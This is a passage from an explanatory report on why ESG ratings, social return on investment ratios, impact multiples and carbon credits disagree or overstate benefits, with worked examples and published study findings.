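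Some measurement divergence comes from the choice of indicator. One agency may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases, and neither choice is obviously wrong. Divergence is harder to justify when agencies record the same public fact. Sustainalytics and Refinitiv both record whether the same person chairs the board and runs the company, but their scores have a correlation of only 0.59. A database that is a year behind, or a different rule for a chair who used to be the chief executive, could produce a gap like that. Even for membership of the UN Global Compact, a public list of companies that have signed up to a set of principles, the correlation is only 0.92.

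In other categories, some agencies' scores are negatively correlated. Companies that Sustainalytics scores well on lobbying tend to score badly with Moody's ESG, and the same is true of Sustainalytics and Refinitiv on indigenous rights.

Rating agencies generally agree less on single categories than on totals, because some differences cancel out when an agency adds up its scores. The average correlation between agencies is 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, against 0.53 for the environment as a whole. An operator who gives an agent one narrow goal, such as good water management, to avoid the disagreement over ESG may therefore end up with a less reliable number than the overall rating.

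If the differences were pure noise, they would be fairly easy to live with. Berg and colleagues found a pattern in them, which they call the rater effect. An agency that gives a company a high score in one category tends to give it high scores in the others too. They measured this by checking how much of the variation in category scores one can predict from different pieces of information:

| What the prediction uses | Variation explained |
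|---|---|
| The company's general level | 22% |
| The company's general level and each agency's general view of it | 38% |
| The company's general level and its level in each category | 47% |
| All of these | 62% |

How a company does in each category explains 47% of the variation in the agencies' category scores. Adding each agency's general view of the company raises this to 62%, and the 15-point rise is called the rater effect. The remaining 38% comes from judgements particular to one agency, one company and one category.

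The cause is uncertain. Agencies may assign analysts to companies rather than to topics, so that an analyst who admires a company judges everything it does favourably. Berg and colleagues learned of another possibility in discussions with S&P Global. Some agencies won't give a company a good score on an indicator if it left the matching question in their questionnaire blank, however well it performs. Their ratings would then partly measure willingness to answer questionnaires, and a company that skips many questions would score badly on many indicators with those agencies but perhaps not with others.

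Whatever the cause, averaging several agencies' scores is a less effective remedy than it looks, because averaging works best on errors that are random.

### What the 6% leaves out

Differences in weights account for only 10% of the disagreement between KLD and Moody's ESG, even though the two agencies' estimated weights differ a great deal. The three heaviest categories are climate risk management, product safety and executive pay for KLD, and diversity, environmental policy and labour practices for Moody's ESG.

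Correlations between categories are probably part of the explanation. The rater effect makes an agency's category scores rise and fall together, and weights matter little when scores do that, as with the 2009 Human Development Index. For S&P Global, a tenth of the categories is enough to explain 75% of the rating. Correlation can't be the full explanation, because Sustainalytics' categories are also strongly correlated, yet it has the highest average weight share of the six agencies, 12%.

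Like main effects, the 6% attributed to weights describes a particular group at a particular time, in this case companies in 2014. It is a poor guide to what happens when someone acts on the rating. A chief executive whose bonus depends on an ESG score will look for the category that earns the most points for the least money, and the weights then matter much more than one would expect from the 6%.

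The distinction between scope and weight is also problematic. In the mining example, B leaves out lobbying, but its rating would be the same if it had measured lobbying and given it a weight of zero. Berg and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but they keep the two separate because agencies don't collect data on attributes outside their scope. This difference matters in practice, since an agency can change a weight immediately but may need years to gather new data. Scope and weight still belong together when the question is how much of the disagreement comes from different views of what matters, and their combined share is 44%.

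MSCI's "exposure scores" complicate the figures further. Besides scoring how well a company handles an issue, MSCI scores how relevant the issue is to that company. Water, for instance, matters more to a brewer than to a bank. Berg and colleagues recognise that these exposure scores are in effect weights that vary from company to company, but they put the 34 scores in categories of their own, which count as scope rather than weight, because no other agency in the study has an equivalent.

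In the published results for each pair of agencies, scope accounts for an average of 68% of the divergence in the five pairs that include MSCI. In the other ten, scope averages 23%, measurement 67% and weight 10%. Counting all the scope divergence in MSCI's pairs as weight divergence would raise the overall share of weight from 6% to about 28%. That is too high, since MSCI also leaves out some ordinary categories, but 6% is probably too low. MSCI also varies its weights by industry, which seems to be why a single formula fits its ratings worse than any other agency's. The decomposition uses the fitted ratings, so it misses some of that variation.

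The line between scope and measurement is no firmer, because it depends on how broad the categories are. The water category contains an S&P Global indicator for "water related risks" and a Refinitiv indicator for water recycling. Berg and colleagues count a difference between them as a difference in measurement, but one could equally call it a difference in scope, since the indicators cover different things. If only identical indicators could share a category, the agencies would have no categories in common and scope would account for all the disagreement. Berg and colleagues reasonably reject this as unrealistic. When they instead used 26 broader categories from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, measurement's share of the disagreement rose to 60%.

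In a different decomposition, based on regressions, scope matters as much as measurement, and weights still play a minor part. Scope and weights together would then account for about half of the disagreement.

Under all these variations, getting agencies to agree on the weights of the categories they share would achieve little by itself. Measurement is also a large part of the problem under any workable set of categories, even if 56% is too precise a figure. But agencies express their values mainly through what they choose to cover, so these findings don't show that ESG disagreement has little to do with values.

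### Would more disclosure help?

If agencies disagree about the facts, asking companies to disclose more seems a natural response. Berg and colleagues recommend that regulators harmonise what companies disclose, so every agency can start from the same reliable, free data.

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, found that rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. The result held when they compared a company with itself over time and when they looked at what happened after governments made disclosure compulsory. Agencies disagreed more about outcomes, such as how much a company emits, than about whether it had a policy.

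A plausible reason is that more information gives analysts more to interpret. If a company publishes nothing about injuries, agencies have to make rough assumptions, which may be similar. Once it publishes injury rates for staff and contractors in twelve countries, each agency must decide which figures to use and what counts as a good rate.

The two positions are compatible. Christensen and co-authors studied the amount of disclosure, while Berg and colleagues want companies to disclose in a common form and agencies to map their data to a common set of categories. But Christensen and co-authors' finding counts against the hope that agencies will disagree less as companies report more.

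### Risk to the company or impact on the world

Rating agencies are often trying to measure different things, in which case their disagreement isn't an error. Some ESG ratings assess how much environmental and social problems threaten a company's finances. Others assess how the company affects people and the environment.

Suppose a drinks company bottles water in a dry region. A risk rating measures whether shortages will hurt its profits, and an impact rating measures how its pumping affects the neighbours. If the company drills deeper wells, its own supply becomes safer, but the neighbours' wells may run dry. The risk rating should then rise and the impact rating should fall, and both agencies would be right. In the decomposition, this would appear as measurement divergence in the water category.

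The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, reports in *ESG (Environmental, Social, Governance) ratings* (2025) that users are confused about what a rating is meant to measure. Of the users in its research, 48% raised concerns about transparency, including unclear objectives and methods, and 55% pointed to weaknesses in agencies' systems and controls, such as outdated or inaccurate data. The transparency concerns fit the view that agencies have different purposes and explain them badly, while the concerns about systems and controls are about ordinary mistakes.

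Berg and colleagues consider differences in scope and weight legitimate, and perhaps desirable, because investors want different things. They object to differences in measurement if ratings are supposed to rest on objective observations. Even so, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ratings, which they say would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate. They also think the noisy ratings contain useful information, especially in the relationship between ESG scores and stock returns.

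Differences of purpose can explain a lot of the disagreement, including some of what the decomposition attributes to measurement. They can't explain a correlation of 0.59 between agencies on who chairs the board, because the correct answer is the same whatever the rating is for. They also don't easily explain the rater effect, which raises or lowers a company's scores in every category, because a difference of purpose should affect some categories more than others. So there is real error in the ratings, though nobody has measured how much of the 56% it accounts for.

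Rating agencies can legitimately measure different things, but if an AI system is told to maximise a rating, choosing one that measures the wrong thing can do as much damage as an error in the rating. If an operator wants to reduce harm but tells the agent to maximise a risk rating, the agent will favour companies that are well protected against the world's problems, including some that cause them. More accurate data would only make the agent better at finding such companies.

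### What the EU and UK rules require

Until 2026, neither the EU nor the UK required ESG rating agencies to have a licence. The EU's ESG Ratings Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/3005, has applied since 2 July 2026, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the agencies directly. ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers* explains that an agency must notify ESMA, receives a temporary listing and then applies for authorisation. Agencies already active on 2 January 2025 had until 2 November 2026 to do this, according to the law firm Linklaters. *ESG Ratings*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, states that small agencies may register under a three-year transitional rule before they need full authorisation.

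The European Commission filled in the details with two further regulations, which A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) summarises. One specifies what agencies must disclose to the public, to users and to the companies they rate. The other specifies how agencies must separate their ratings from their other business, but agencies still choose their own rating methods.

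The UK is about two years behind. The FCA published its final rules on 3 November 2026. According to its *PS26/22*, agencies can apply for authorisation from 24 June 2027 and will need it from 29 June 2028, unless an exclusion applies. On 25 November the FCA set out the fees agencies will have to pay, as reported in BusinessGreen's *FCA sets out regulatory fees for ESG ratings providers* (2026).

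The UK rules cover transparency, governance, systems and controls, conflicts of interest, and how agencies deal with users and rated companies. They regulate how agencies produce and communicate ratings, but do not prescribe a view of sustainability or a methodology (Wraight, 2026, *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation*).

In a consultation paper of December 2025, the FCA proposed that every agency publish whether its ratings assess risks, impacts or something else, which factors they cover, how it weights or aggregates those factors, and how it uses AI. Users and rated companies would also get the criteria, weights and data sources behind each rating, and an explanation of how the agency fills data gaps. Agencies could withhold trade secrets if they explained what they were leaving out and why, though the FCA expected this to be rare. Rated companies would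 have a chance to correct factual errors.

Of these proposals, only the right to correct errors and the planned checks on data quality would clearly reduce disagreement. A company could point out, for example, that its chair and chief executive are two different people, but it would have less reason to correct mistakes in its favour. The other proposals would make scope, weights and purpose visible without making them more similar across agencies, which is a defensible aim if many of the differences are legitimate. Disclosure would at least let an operator check whether a rating concerns risk or impact before giving it to an agent.

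The UK regime doesn't cover every rating an agent might use. It excludes asset managers that produce their own ratings solely to market their funds, and index providers that use their own ratings only to build their indices. The rules for their existing business still apply, and the FCA said in 2025 that it would assess whether those rules are strict enough.

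## How social return ratios turn outcomes into money

Investors can buy several ESG ratings of the same company and see how far they disagree. A charity usually has only one analysis of its social return on investment (SROI), often one it paid for itself, so there is no second result to compare it with. Another analyst could reach a very different ratio, because each analyst multiplies together their own judgements of what a programme changed, how long the change will last and what it is worth.

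The method began in the 1990s at the Roberts Enterprise Development Fund, an American foundation that wanted to compare the effects of its grants with their cost. In Britain the SROI Network, later renamed Social Value UK and now the Institute for Social Value, published a guide for charities in 2009. Social Value International, a global body, now sets the rules.

### From forty jobs to a ratio

The analyst first asks the people a programme affects what has changed in their lives, for better or worse. These changes are the outcomes. For each one, the analyst estimates how many people experienced it and chooses a money value for one year of it, called a financial proxy.

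Social Value International's *Standards for Applying the Principles of Social Value* (2026) require the analyst to subtract deadweight, the share of an outcome that would have happened without the programme. This serves the same purpose as the counterfactual baseline for a carbon credit. Attribution divides the credit for the rest between the programme and anyone else who helped, such as a college or a job centre. Displacement is the harm or lost benefit elsewhere, for instance when a participant gets a job that another applicant would otherwise have had.

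The analyst also has to decide how long the outcome lasts (its duration) and how quickly it fades (its drop-off). Discounting then makes a benefit in a later year count for less than the same benefit now. The last step is to divide the total by the programme's cost. For a single outcome, the ratio is

SROI = N × v × (1 − d) × a × (1 − p) × T ÷ C

where N is the number of people, v the value of one year, d the deadweight, a the programme's share of the credit, p the displacement and C the cost. T is the duration in years, reduced for drop-off (f) and discounting (r):

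T = 1 + k + k² + …, with one term for each year and k = (1 − f) ÷ (1 + r)

If the analyst ignores both, T is the number of years. When a programme has several outcomes, the analyst adds their values before dividing.

Suppose a programme costs £100,000 and 40 of its participants find work. Two analysts agree to value each job at £10,000 a year. Neither finds displacement or applies drop-off or discounting.

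| Step | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 people at £10,000 | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| After deadweight (A 25%, B 50%) | £300,000 | £200,000 |
| Programme's share (A 80%, B 50%) | £240,000 | £100,000 |
| Over the duration (A three years, B one) | £720,000 | £100,000 |
| Divided by £100,000 | 7.2 | 1.0 |

Both analysts can defend their figures. Analyst A might point out that most participants had been out of work for years, that they gave the programme most of the credit, and that people from earlier courses had kept their jobs. Analyst B might reply that local employers were hiring, that a college had trained many of the same people, and that nobody has followed this group beyond the first year.

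Duration matters most. A's ratio would fall from 7.2 to 4.8 if it adopted only B's deadweight, to 4.5 if it adopted only B's attribution, and to 2.4 if it adopted only B's duration. None of these differences is extraordinary, but together they raise A's ratio relative to B's by 1.5 × 1.6 × 3, or a factor of 7.2.

Discounting has little effect over so short a period. At 3.5% a year it would lower A's ratio to 7.0, while a drop-off of 30% a year would lower it to 5.3.

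### Adding value and sharing credit

Analyst B may have deducted some of the same jobs twice. Suppose B's 50% deadweight came from a comparison group of similar people who had access to the college and the job centre but not to the programme, and who found work at half the participants' rate. That comparison already removes the jobs that the college and the job centre would have produced on their own. Without the deduction for attribution, B's ratio would be 2.0.

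Sharing credit between organisations prevents double counting. If a person needed both the college course and the programme to get a job, taking away either would lose the job, so both organisations could claim full credit for it. A council that added up their reports would then count the job twice. But a funder deciding whether to close the programme needs to know how many jobs would be lost, and the programme's share of the credit doesn't measure this. An AI agent choosing where to send the next £100,000 also needs to know how many jobs depend on its decision.

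### Money values are weights

The money values in an SROI report act as weights. If a year in work is valued at £10,000 and a year without loneliness at £2,500, a year in work counts as much as four years without loneliness. Readers may easily miss this because a sum in pounds looks like a fact.

According to the Skoll Centre's *Re-evaluating Investment Risk & Return*, SROI analysts generally put a value either on the change in a person's life or on what the public sector saves. Savings are easier to document. When someone finds work, the government pays less in benefits and collects more in tax. But the savings method gives no value to a benefit that saves the government nothing, however much it matters to the person.

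Willingness to pay puts a price on the outcome itself. Researchers either ask people what they would pay for it or infer the amount from what they buy. The estimates depend on how much money people have, and many people have never thought about paying for outcomes such as more self-confidence.

Well-being valuation avoids asking people for a price. Researchers take a large survey in which people report their income, their circumstances and how satisfied they are with life, and estimate how much satisfaction changes with each. The UK Social Value Bank, a list of ready-made values, draws on national datasets including the British Household Panel Survey, as NHS Lothian's *Appendix 10 Summary of UK Social Value Bank Methodology* (2026) explains. It converts changes in well-being into pounds using the effect of extra income on well-being. A simple version of the calculation starts from

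S = β ln(M) + γJ + other factors

where S is life satisfaction, M is income, and J is 1 for someone in work and 0 for someone out of work. The value of being in work is then the amount of income a person could give up and still be as satisfied as before they got the job:

V = M × (1 − e^(−γ/β))

If income is £24,000, γ is 0.4 and β is 1.2, V is about £6,800. This excludes wages, because the calculation holds income constant. The figure is sensitive to β, which is hard to estimate, partly because cheerful people may find it easier to earn more. If β were 0.6, the value would be £11,700. The result also depends on how the researcher frames the question. Someone out of work would need extra income of M × (e^(γ/β) − 1), or about £9,500 with the original figures, to be as satisfied as if they had a job.

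The choice between methods can change which programme looks better. Suppose a jobs programme and a befriending programme cost the same. After all deductions, the first puts 40 people in work for a year and the second relieves 100 people of loneliness for a year. The values below are invented.

| Method | A year in work | A year without loneliness | Jobs programme | Befriending programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
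| Public savings | £10,000 | £500 | £400,000 | £50,000 |
| Willingness to pay | £6,000 | £1,500 | £240,000 | £150,000 |
| Well-being valuation | £6,800 | £5,000 | £272,000 | £500,000 |

A year in work is worth 20 years without loneliness under the first method, four under the second and 1.4 under the third. The jobs programme scores eight times as high as the loneliness programme on public savings but only slightly more than half as high on well-being, though nobody disputes what either programme achieved. Many reports also mix the methods, counting one outcome as a saving to the government and another as a gain in well-being, so the exchange rate between them has no clear meaning.

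Krlev, Münscher and Mülbert (2013), in *Social Return on Investment (SROI)*, call for standard databases of money values so that analysts can at least make comparable assessments. Such databases have since grown very large, and the Skoll Centre describes one, built for companies, that holds more than 100,000 values. Social Value International standardises the process rather than the values, and it requires analysts who use money to justify how their figures reflect what matters to the people affected. These aims conflict. A value that reflects how much one group of young people cares about confidence may be wrong for another group. A national value makes two reports comparable, but it applies the same figure to people who might reject it.

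### What published ratios look like

*From Principles to Practice* (2026) analyses 383 SROI reports from 2004 to 2025, taken from the practitioners' own database. The median ratio is 4.44 to 1, and the ratios range from 0.83 to 65. Even the lowest ratio is close to break-even, so organisations with disappointing ratios probably tend not to publish them.

Some programmes achieve more per pound than others, so a wide range of ratios doesn't prove that analysts made errors. To separate real differences from differences between analysts, researchers would need several independent analyses of the same programmes, as Berg and colleagues had for companies. The nearest evidence comes from reviews of similar programmes. The Ludwig Boltzmann Institute for Health Technology Assessment's *Social return on investment* (2017), an Austrian review of studies on child and youth health, found that results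 depended heavily on the method, although the programmes also differed a lot. Pathak and Dattani (2014), in *Social return on investment*, also describe great variability in how analysts apply SROI.

Krlev and colleagues reviewed 114 studies published between 2000 and early 2012, of which 70 were British. The organisation being evaluated had commissioned and paid for 46% of the studies. Private consultancies carried out 56% and academic institutions only 7%. The consultants had to choose the deadweight and duration for a client who would probably have preferred a higher ratio, though this doesn't mean they were dishonest.

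The studies' coverage was also uneven. Of the 114 studies, 98 counted individuals as beneficiaries, 98 counted the state, 27 counted the local community and six counted the environment. Many studies of life coaching and similar support avoided pricing outcomes such as self-esteem and counted only what public services saved, which has the same effect on the ratio as valuing self-esteem at zero. About half of that group scored low on how completely their indicators covered the programme's effects.

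Krlev and colleagues regard a control group, which differs from the participants only in not having taken part, as the best evidence for estimating deadweight. They rank measuring the same people before and after as second best, because other things may have changed in the meantime. They accept that control groups are expensive, and the SROI Network's quality criteria put more weight on involving the people affected. Those people know a great deal about what changed for them, but a participant who has found work can only guess whether they would have found it without help.

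*From Principles to Practice* checked reports for four of the deductions: deadweight, attribution, displacement and drop-off. It found all four in 5.2% of reports and none in 87%. It also estimated by simulation that the median ratio would have been 2.23, about half the published figure, if the other reports had made the standard deductions.

These figures are uncertain. *Methodological Quality Analysis*, a companion page, explains that the quality scores come from a program that searched the reports for keywords and patterns, after its developers had read 30 reports by hand. The program found financial proxies in only 14.4% of the reports, even though every SROI ratio requires money values. It probably missed many deductions too, for example where an analyst put them in a spreadsheet or used different words. If so, the simulation deducted the same things a second time, and 2.23 is too low.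 The real median is probably between the two figures.

Comparisons between reports are more informative, as long as the computer program missed about as much in each kind of report. Forecasts, which estimate a programme's value in advance, were three to five times as likely to include the deductions as evaluations of completed programmes were. This is probably because forecasters have to write down their assumptions, while evaluators can start from observed results and forget that some would have happened anyway. Reports that had passed Social Value International's assurance process, an independent check of the analysis, met 57.7% of the organisation's principles on average, compared with 37.9% for other reports.

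Critics have long suspected that organisations compete to report higher ratios. The SROI Network (2013) tested this on about 140 reports and found that the trend line for the ratios rose from 5 to 5.9 over seven years. Leaving out one report that claimed 37 to 1 gives a slightly larger rise, from 4.5 to 5.5. Among assured reports, which had been independently checked, the trend fell from 5.2 to 4.5. The Network concluded that assurance was narrowing the range of acceptable judgements. The fall is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the range narrowed, and organisations that volunteer for assurance may be more careful to begin with.

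### Fujiwara's objections

In October 2015 the economist Daniel Fujiwara published *The Seven Principle Problems with SROI*, which applied lessons from the long debate over cost-benefit analysis. He objected to how SROI analysts put money values on well-being, but not to the practice itself. His consultancy, Simetrica, later developed such values for the UK Social Value Bank under the name Simetrica-Jacobs. Social Value UK (2015) replied a month later and conceded a good deal.

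One objection was that SROI had no clear ethical basis. An analyst who adds up benefits to different people needs a theory of what makes a society better off, such as the total of everyone's well-being, and the SROI guide didn't include one. Social Value UK pointed to its stated aim of reducing inequality and environmental damage and improving well-being, but agreed that it should develop this further. The aim doesn't specify how much reduction in inequality makes up for a given loss of well-being, so the money values have to set that rate.

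Fujiwara argued that SROI gives more weight to the outcomes of the rich. If a wealthy resident would pay £200 for a safer street and a poor one £20, an analyst who uses willingness to pay will count the same improvement as ten times as valuable for the wealthy resident. Well-being valuation can have the same flaw, because V in the formula above rises in proportion to income, but an analyst can remove it by using a single national income figure for everybody. Social Value UK acknowledged that some valuation techniques favour richer people, but argued that most organisations don't listen at all to the people they affect, so even imperfect valuations are a step forward.

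Fujiwara also thought that SROI analysts used weak statistical methods to establish cause and effect, and outdated valuation methods. Social Value UK agreed that analysts needed more guidance, but replied that he was asking for the rigour of central government policy evaluation. A small charity that asks its clients what would have happened anyway may learn which of them need its help most, even if their answers would not satisfy a statistician. Higher standards might discourage such charities from measuring anything and send them back to gut feeling or to methods that count only the intended benefits.

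The disagreement over costs and harms was narrower, but it directly affects the ratio. SROI guidance is to subtract harms from benefits rather than add them to costs. Suppose a programme costs £100,000, produces benefits of £300,000 and causes harm of £100,000. Subtracting the harm from the benefits gives a ratio of 2.0, while adding it to the cost gives 1.5. The net gain to society is £100,000 either way, so the choice can change how a funder ranks programmes by ratio but not by net gain.

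Social Value UK's "good enough" defence is strong when a charity uses SROI to improve its own work. If the analyst makes the same mistakes every year, the charity can still see which of its services does more good. The defence is much weaker when a funder compares charities, since their ratios may differ only because one analyst assumed the benefits last three years and another assumed one.

Practitioners have given the same warning. Krlev and colleagues list the SROI Network's guide among the sources that advise against using the method to compare organisations, even two in the same field. The Network described the ratio as most useful for internal management and board discussions, and Social Value UK warns that a ratio is dangerous without the information behind it. But Social Value International wants organisations to compare options when they plan their activities, provided the forecasts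 are equally rigorous and involve the people affected to the same degree.

Its 2026 Standards also require organisations to disclose any ratio as a range. For the jobs programme, a realistic range might be 1.0 to 7.2, from which a funder could see that the evidence can't yet distinguish a modest programme from an outstanding one. But an AI agent told to fund the highest ratio needs a single figure, so its operator would have to pick a point in the range. Picking the top would lead the agent to favour programmes with the most uncertain results, while picking the bottom would lead it to favour those that have already paid for good evidence.

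### The investors' version

Impact investors, who want social benefit as well as profit, use a similar ratio called the impact multiple of money. The Rise Fund, an impact fund run by the private equity firm TPG, developed it with the Bridgespan Group, a non-profit consultancy. *Calculating the Value of Impact Investing* (Addy, Chorengel and colleagues, 2019) explains the calculation using the example of the fund's stake in EverFi, an education company whose products include an online course about alcohol for American students.

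A randomised trial found that the course reduced alcohol-related incidents, such as risky or embarrassing behaviour, by about 11%. Rise expected 2.2 million students to take it over five years, which implied 239,350 fewer incidents. Assuming that 0.015% of incidents are deaths, Rise estimated that the course would save 36 lives. It valued each life at $5.4 million, a figure from the US Department of Transportation, and so valued the course at about $194 million.

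Rise then reduced the estimate to allow for weaknesses in the evidence, and added the value of other courses and of benefits after the five years. The total came to $534 million. Rise had paid $100 million for half of the company, so it claimed half of the benefit, $267 million, and reported a multiple of 2.7.

The explicit reduction for weak evidence is an improvement on most SROI reports, and the trial is better evidence than participants' guesses. But the trial measured incidents, while the money value depends on deaths, so the calculation assumes that the course prevents fatal incidents at the same rate as embarrassing ones. Rise required a multiple of at least 2.5 to invest, and an estimate only 7% lower would have put EverFi below that minimum.

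Rise also attributes outcomes differently. An SROI analyst asks what would have happened without the programme, whereas Rise takes credit in proportion to the shares it owns. If another investor would have bought the same stake and run the company the same way, Rise's money made no difference to the students, but its multiple is still 2.7. If Rise had paid $80 million for the same shares, the multiple would have been 3.3, even with the same number of students taking the course.

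## How carbon credits are counted and checked

Carbon credits are counted in tonnes of carbon dioxide, which do the same damage wherever they come from, whereas an SROI analyst has to decide what a year without loneliness is worth in pounds. But credits that trade as identical often represent very different outcomes, according to Brookings' *Improving Carbon Credit Markets* (2026). Most credits are for emissions that a project avoided rather than for carbon it removed from the air. Nobody can measure avoided emissions directly, because they never entered the atmosphere.

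### The crediting formula

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, set out the calculation. In simplified form it is

Credits = B − P − L

B is the baseline, the emissions that would have occurred without the project, and P is the emissions that occurred with it. L is leakage, the emissions the project pushes elsewhere, as when loggers who lose access to one forest cut down another. Researchers can estimate P from satellite images or meter readings, and they can at least look for L, but they cannot observe B because the project went ahead.

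Suppose a project protects 100,000 hectares of tropical forest, and clearing a hectare releases 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In one year the forest loses 250 hectares, and loggers clear another 50 hectares elsewhere because of the project. The number of credits the project earns depends on how much forest its developer assumes would have been lost without it.

| | Assumed loss of 0.4% a year | Assumed loss of 0.5% a year | Assumed loss of 0.7% a year |
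|---|---|---|---|
| Hectares lost without the project | 400 | 500 | 700 |
| Baseline emissions (tonnes) | 200,000 | 250,000 | 350,000 |
| Project emissions (tonnes) | 125,000 | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| Leakage (tonnes) | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Credits | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

Raising the assumed rate of loss from 0.4% to 0.5%, or one more hectare in every thousand, doubles the credits, and raising it to 0.7% doubles them again. If the true rate were 0.3%, the project would have avoided no loss. The credits are this sensitive because they are a small difference between large numbers. At an assumed rate of 0.4%, the baseline is four times the credits, so a baseline that is 1% too high produces 4% too many credits.

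These rates are close to real ones. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines REDD+ projects, which earn credits by reducing deforestation and forest degradation, usually in developing countries. Developers of the first projects picked a reference area, measured how fast its forest had disappeared in the past, and used that rate to predict what would happen to the project's forest without the project. For 17 projects, the paper compares the reference areas with control areas that closely resembled the protected forest. While the projects were running, the median reference area lost 0.69% of its forest a year and the median control area lost 0.41%.

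With only 17 projects, that gap isn't statistically significant. But the reference areas were significantly easier to reach and less forested than the projects, and people are more likely to clear forest that is easier to reach. At one Peruvian project, the average travel time was 13.8 hours to the reference area and 25.5 hours to the protected forest, although the two areas were next to each other.

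### Additionality and permanence

A project is additional if it would not have gone ahead without the money from selling credits. If a company would have built a wind farm anyway, the wind farm's emissions savings belong in the baseline, and it should earn no credits. *Project-Based Carbon Credit Markets* (Broekhoff, Conley and Patnaik, 2026) lists the usual signs that a project may not be additional, which are that it is profitable without credits, required by law, or normal business practice. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a United Nations programme that was once the world's largest source of credits, nevertheless issued them to coal-fired power plants in India and to dams built by state-owned power companies in China.

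Over-crediting can happen even when nobody exaggerates, because participation is voluntary. For example, one forest owner might plan to log 0.3% of their forest a year and another 0.7%, while a crediting programme gives both the regional average of 0.5% as a baseline. The first owner earns credits for changing nothing. The second would have to cut planned logging by over a quarter before earning any, and so has less reason to join. If only the first joins, the programme over-credits even though its regional average is correct.

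In California's offset programme, the forests that joined had long been logged more lightly than the forests used to set the baseline. Economists call this adverse selection. It also affects prices. Broekhoff and co-authors point out that low-quality credits tend to be the cheapest because they cost little to produce. An AI agent told to buy as many tonnes as possible with a fixed budget would therefore tend to buy low-quality credits.

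Permanence means the carbon stays out of the atmosphere. If a company offsets emissions from coal by paying to protect a forest, and the forest later burns down, the climate is no better off. Crediting programmes insure against this by setting aside some credits from forest projects in a buffer pool. They monitor and make up for losses for 5 to 100 years, depending on the programme. The pools may be too small. A study of 57 forestry projects, described by Probst and colleagues, found that developers received on average 26.5% more credits than a prudent allowance for such losses would have permitted.

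### Who chooses the baseline and who checks it

A developer who wants to sell credits first needs a methodology, the rules for calculating credits from a particular type of project. Under many programmes, developers draft these methodologies themselves and submit them for approval. The developer then applies the methodology, which for the early forest projects included choosing the reference area. An auditor checks the plan and later the results. If the project passes, the crediting programme issues the credits. Verra, an American non-profit, runs the largest independent programme.

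According to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), the project developer hires and pays the auditor, while the programme only decides which auditors are eligible. There are hundreds of auditing firms, and a strict one may lose its next contract to a lenient one. Buyers do little to discourage lenient auditing, since they often can't judge the quality of credits themselves.

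Cynthia Giles, a former official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the law professor Cary Coglianese examined 95 Verra projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits significantly. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had validated at least one of them. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to a few bad firms, but it doesn't show how often auditors approve projects they shouldn't, because a firm that has checked hundreds of projects could easily have approved one of the 95. Giles told Mongabay that she doesn't blame the auditors and that "the system itself makes independent reviews impossible."

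Having someone else pay the auditors would remove the conflict of interest, but it wouldn't fix bad rules. One of the four Verra methodologies that Swinfield and colleagues examined had no defined requirement for the reference area to be similar to the project in its exposure to deforestation, so an honest auditor could have approved a very misleading comparison without breaking any rule.

### How many credits represent real reductions

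To estimate how many credits are real, Probst and colleagues looked for studies that compared projects with a credible alternative, such as households that didn't receive a new stove, or the same factory before it could earn credits. They found 14 studies of 2,346 crediting projects. They also found 51 studies of similar work that didn't involve credits, which they used only to help explain the results. For each crediting project they calculated an "offset achievement ratio":

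OAR = A × I ÷ C

C is the number of credits the project received, and I is the researchers' own estimate of B − P − L. A is an additionality factor that ranges from 0, for a project that would have happened anyway, to 1, for a project that is fully additional.

The analysis covered projects and methodologies that had produced 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued so far. An estimated 812 million of them did not represent real reductions. The paper puts the real share at less than 16%, although these totals imply 16.5%. The share varies widely by project type.

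| Type of project | Real reductions as a share of credits | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power, China | 0% | Wind farms with credits were no less viable than those without |
| Improved forest management, United States | 0% | Forests with lighter logging joined |
| Efficient cookstoves | 10.8% | Developers overestimated how much people used the stoves and how much fuel they saved |
| Destroying SF₆, an industrial gas | 16.4% | Factories produced more of the gas |
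| Avoided deforestation | 24.7% | Baselines were too high |
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68.3% | Factories produced more of the gas, but by a smaller factor |

The cookstove studies show how a plausible baseline can fail. In a randomised trial in India, 96 of 187 households received an efficient stove, and the researchers found no significant difference in firewood use between the two groups. Of the households with a new stove, 40% kept using the old one as well, and some may have cooked larger meals. The most reliable cookstove methodology measures stove or fuel use with a meter. Others rely on occasional surveys, in which people may say what they think the developer wants to hear.

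Destroying industrial gases is usually additional, because factories have no other reason to pay for it. But the credits were worth so much that some factories had an incentive to make more of the gas just to destroy it. Two Russian SF₆ projects suddenly increased their output of waste gas when this began to earn them more credits, producing up to 85 times the standard estimate.

The 16% figure has several limitations. Of the 2,346 projects, 1,966 are wind farms in China and India, and the calculation excluded the Indian ones. The two zeros in the table mean "no statistically significant effect", so a real effect too small for the studies to detect would raise the total. Several of the researchers also reviewed their own studies. Many of the credits are old, and Verra and Gold Standard, another large programme, have since stopped accepting wind power projects in most countries. The figure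 is therefore not an estimate of the share of good credits on sale today.

The figure may also be too generous because the wind studies tested only additionality, the gas studies ignored leakage, and none of the estimates allows for forests that burn down later. Probst and colleagues regard 812 million as a lower bound on the number of credits not backed by real reductions, because other types of project have similar problems.

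### Objections from the industry and newer estimates

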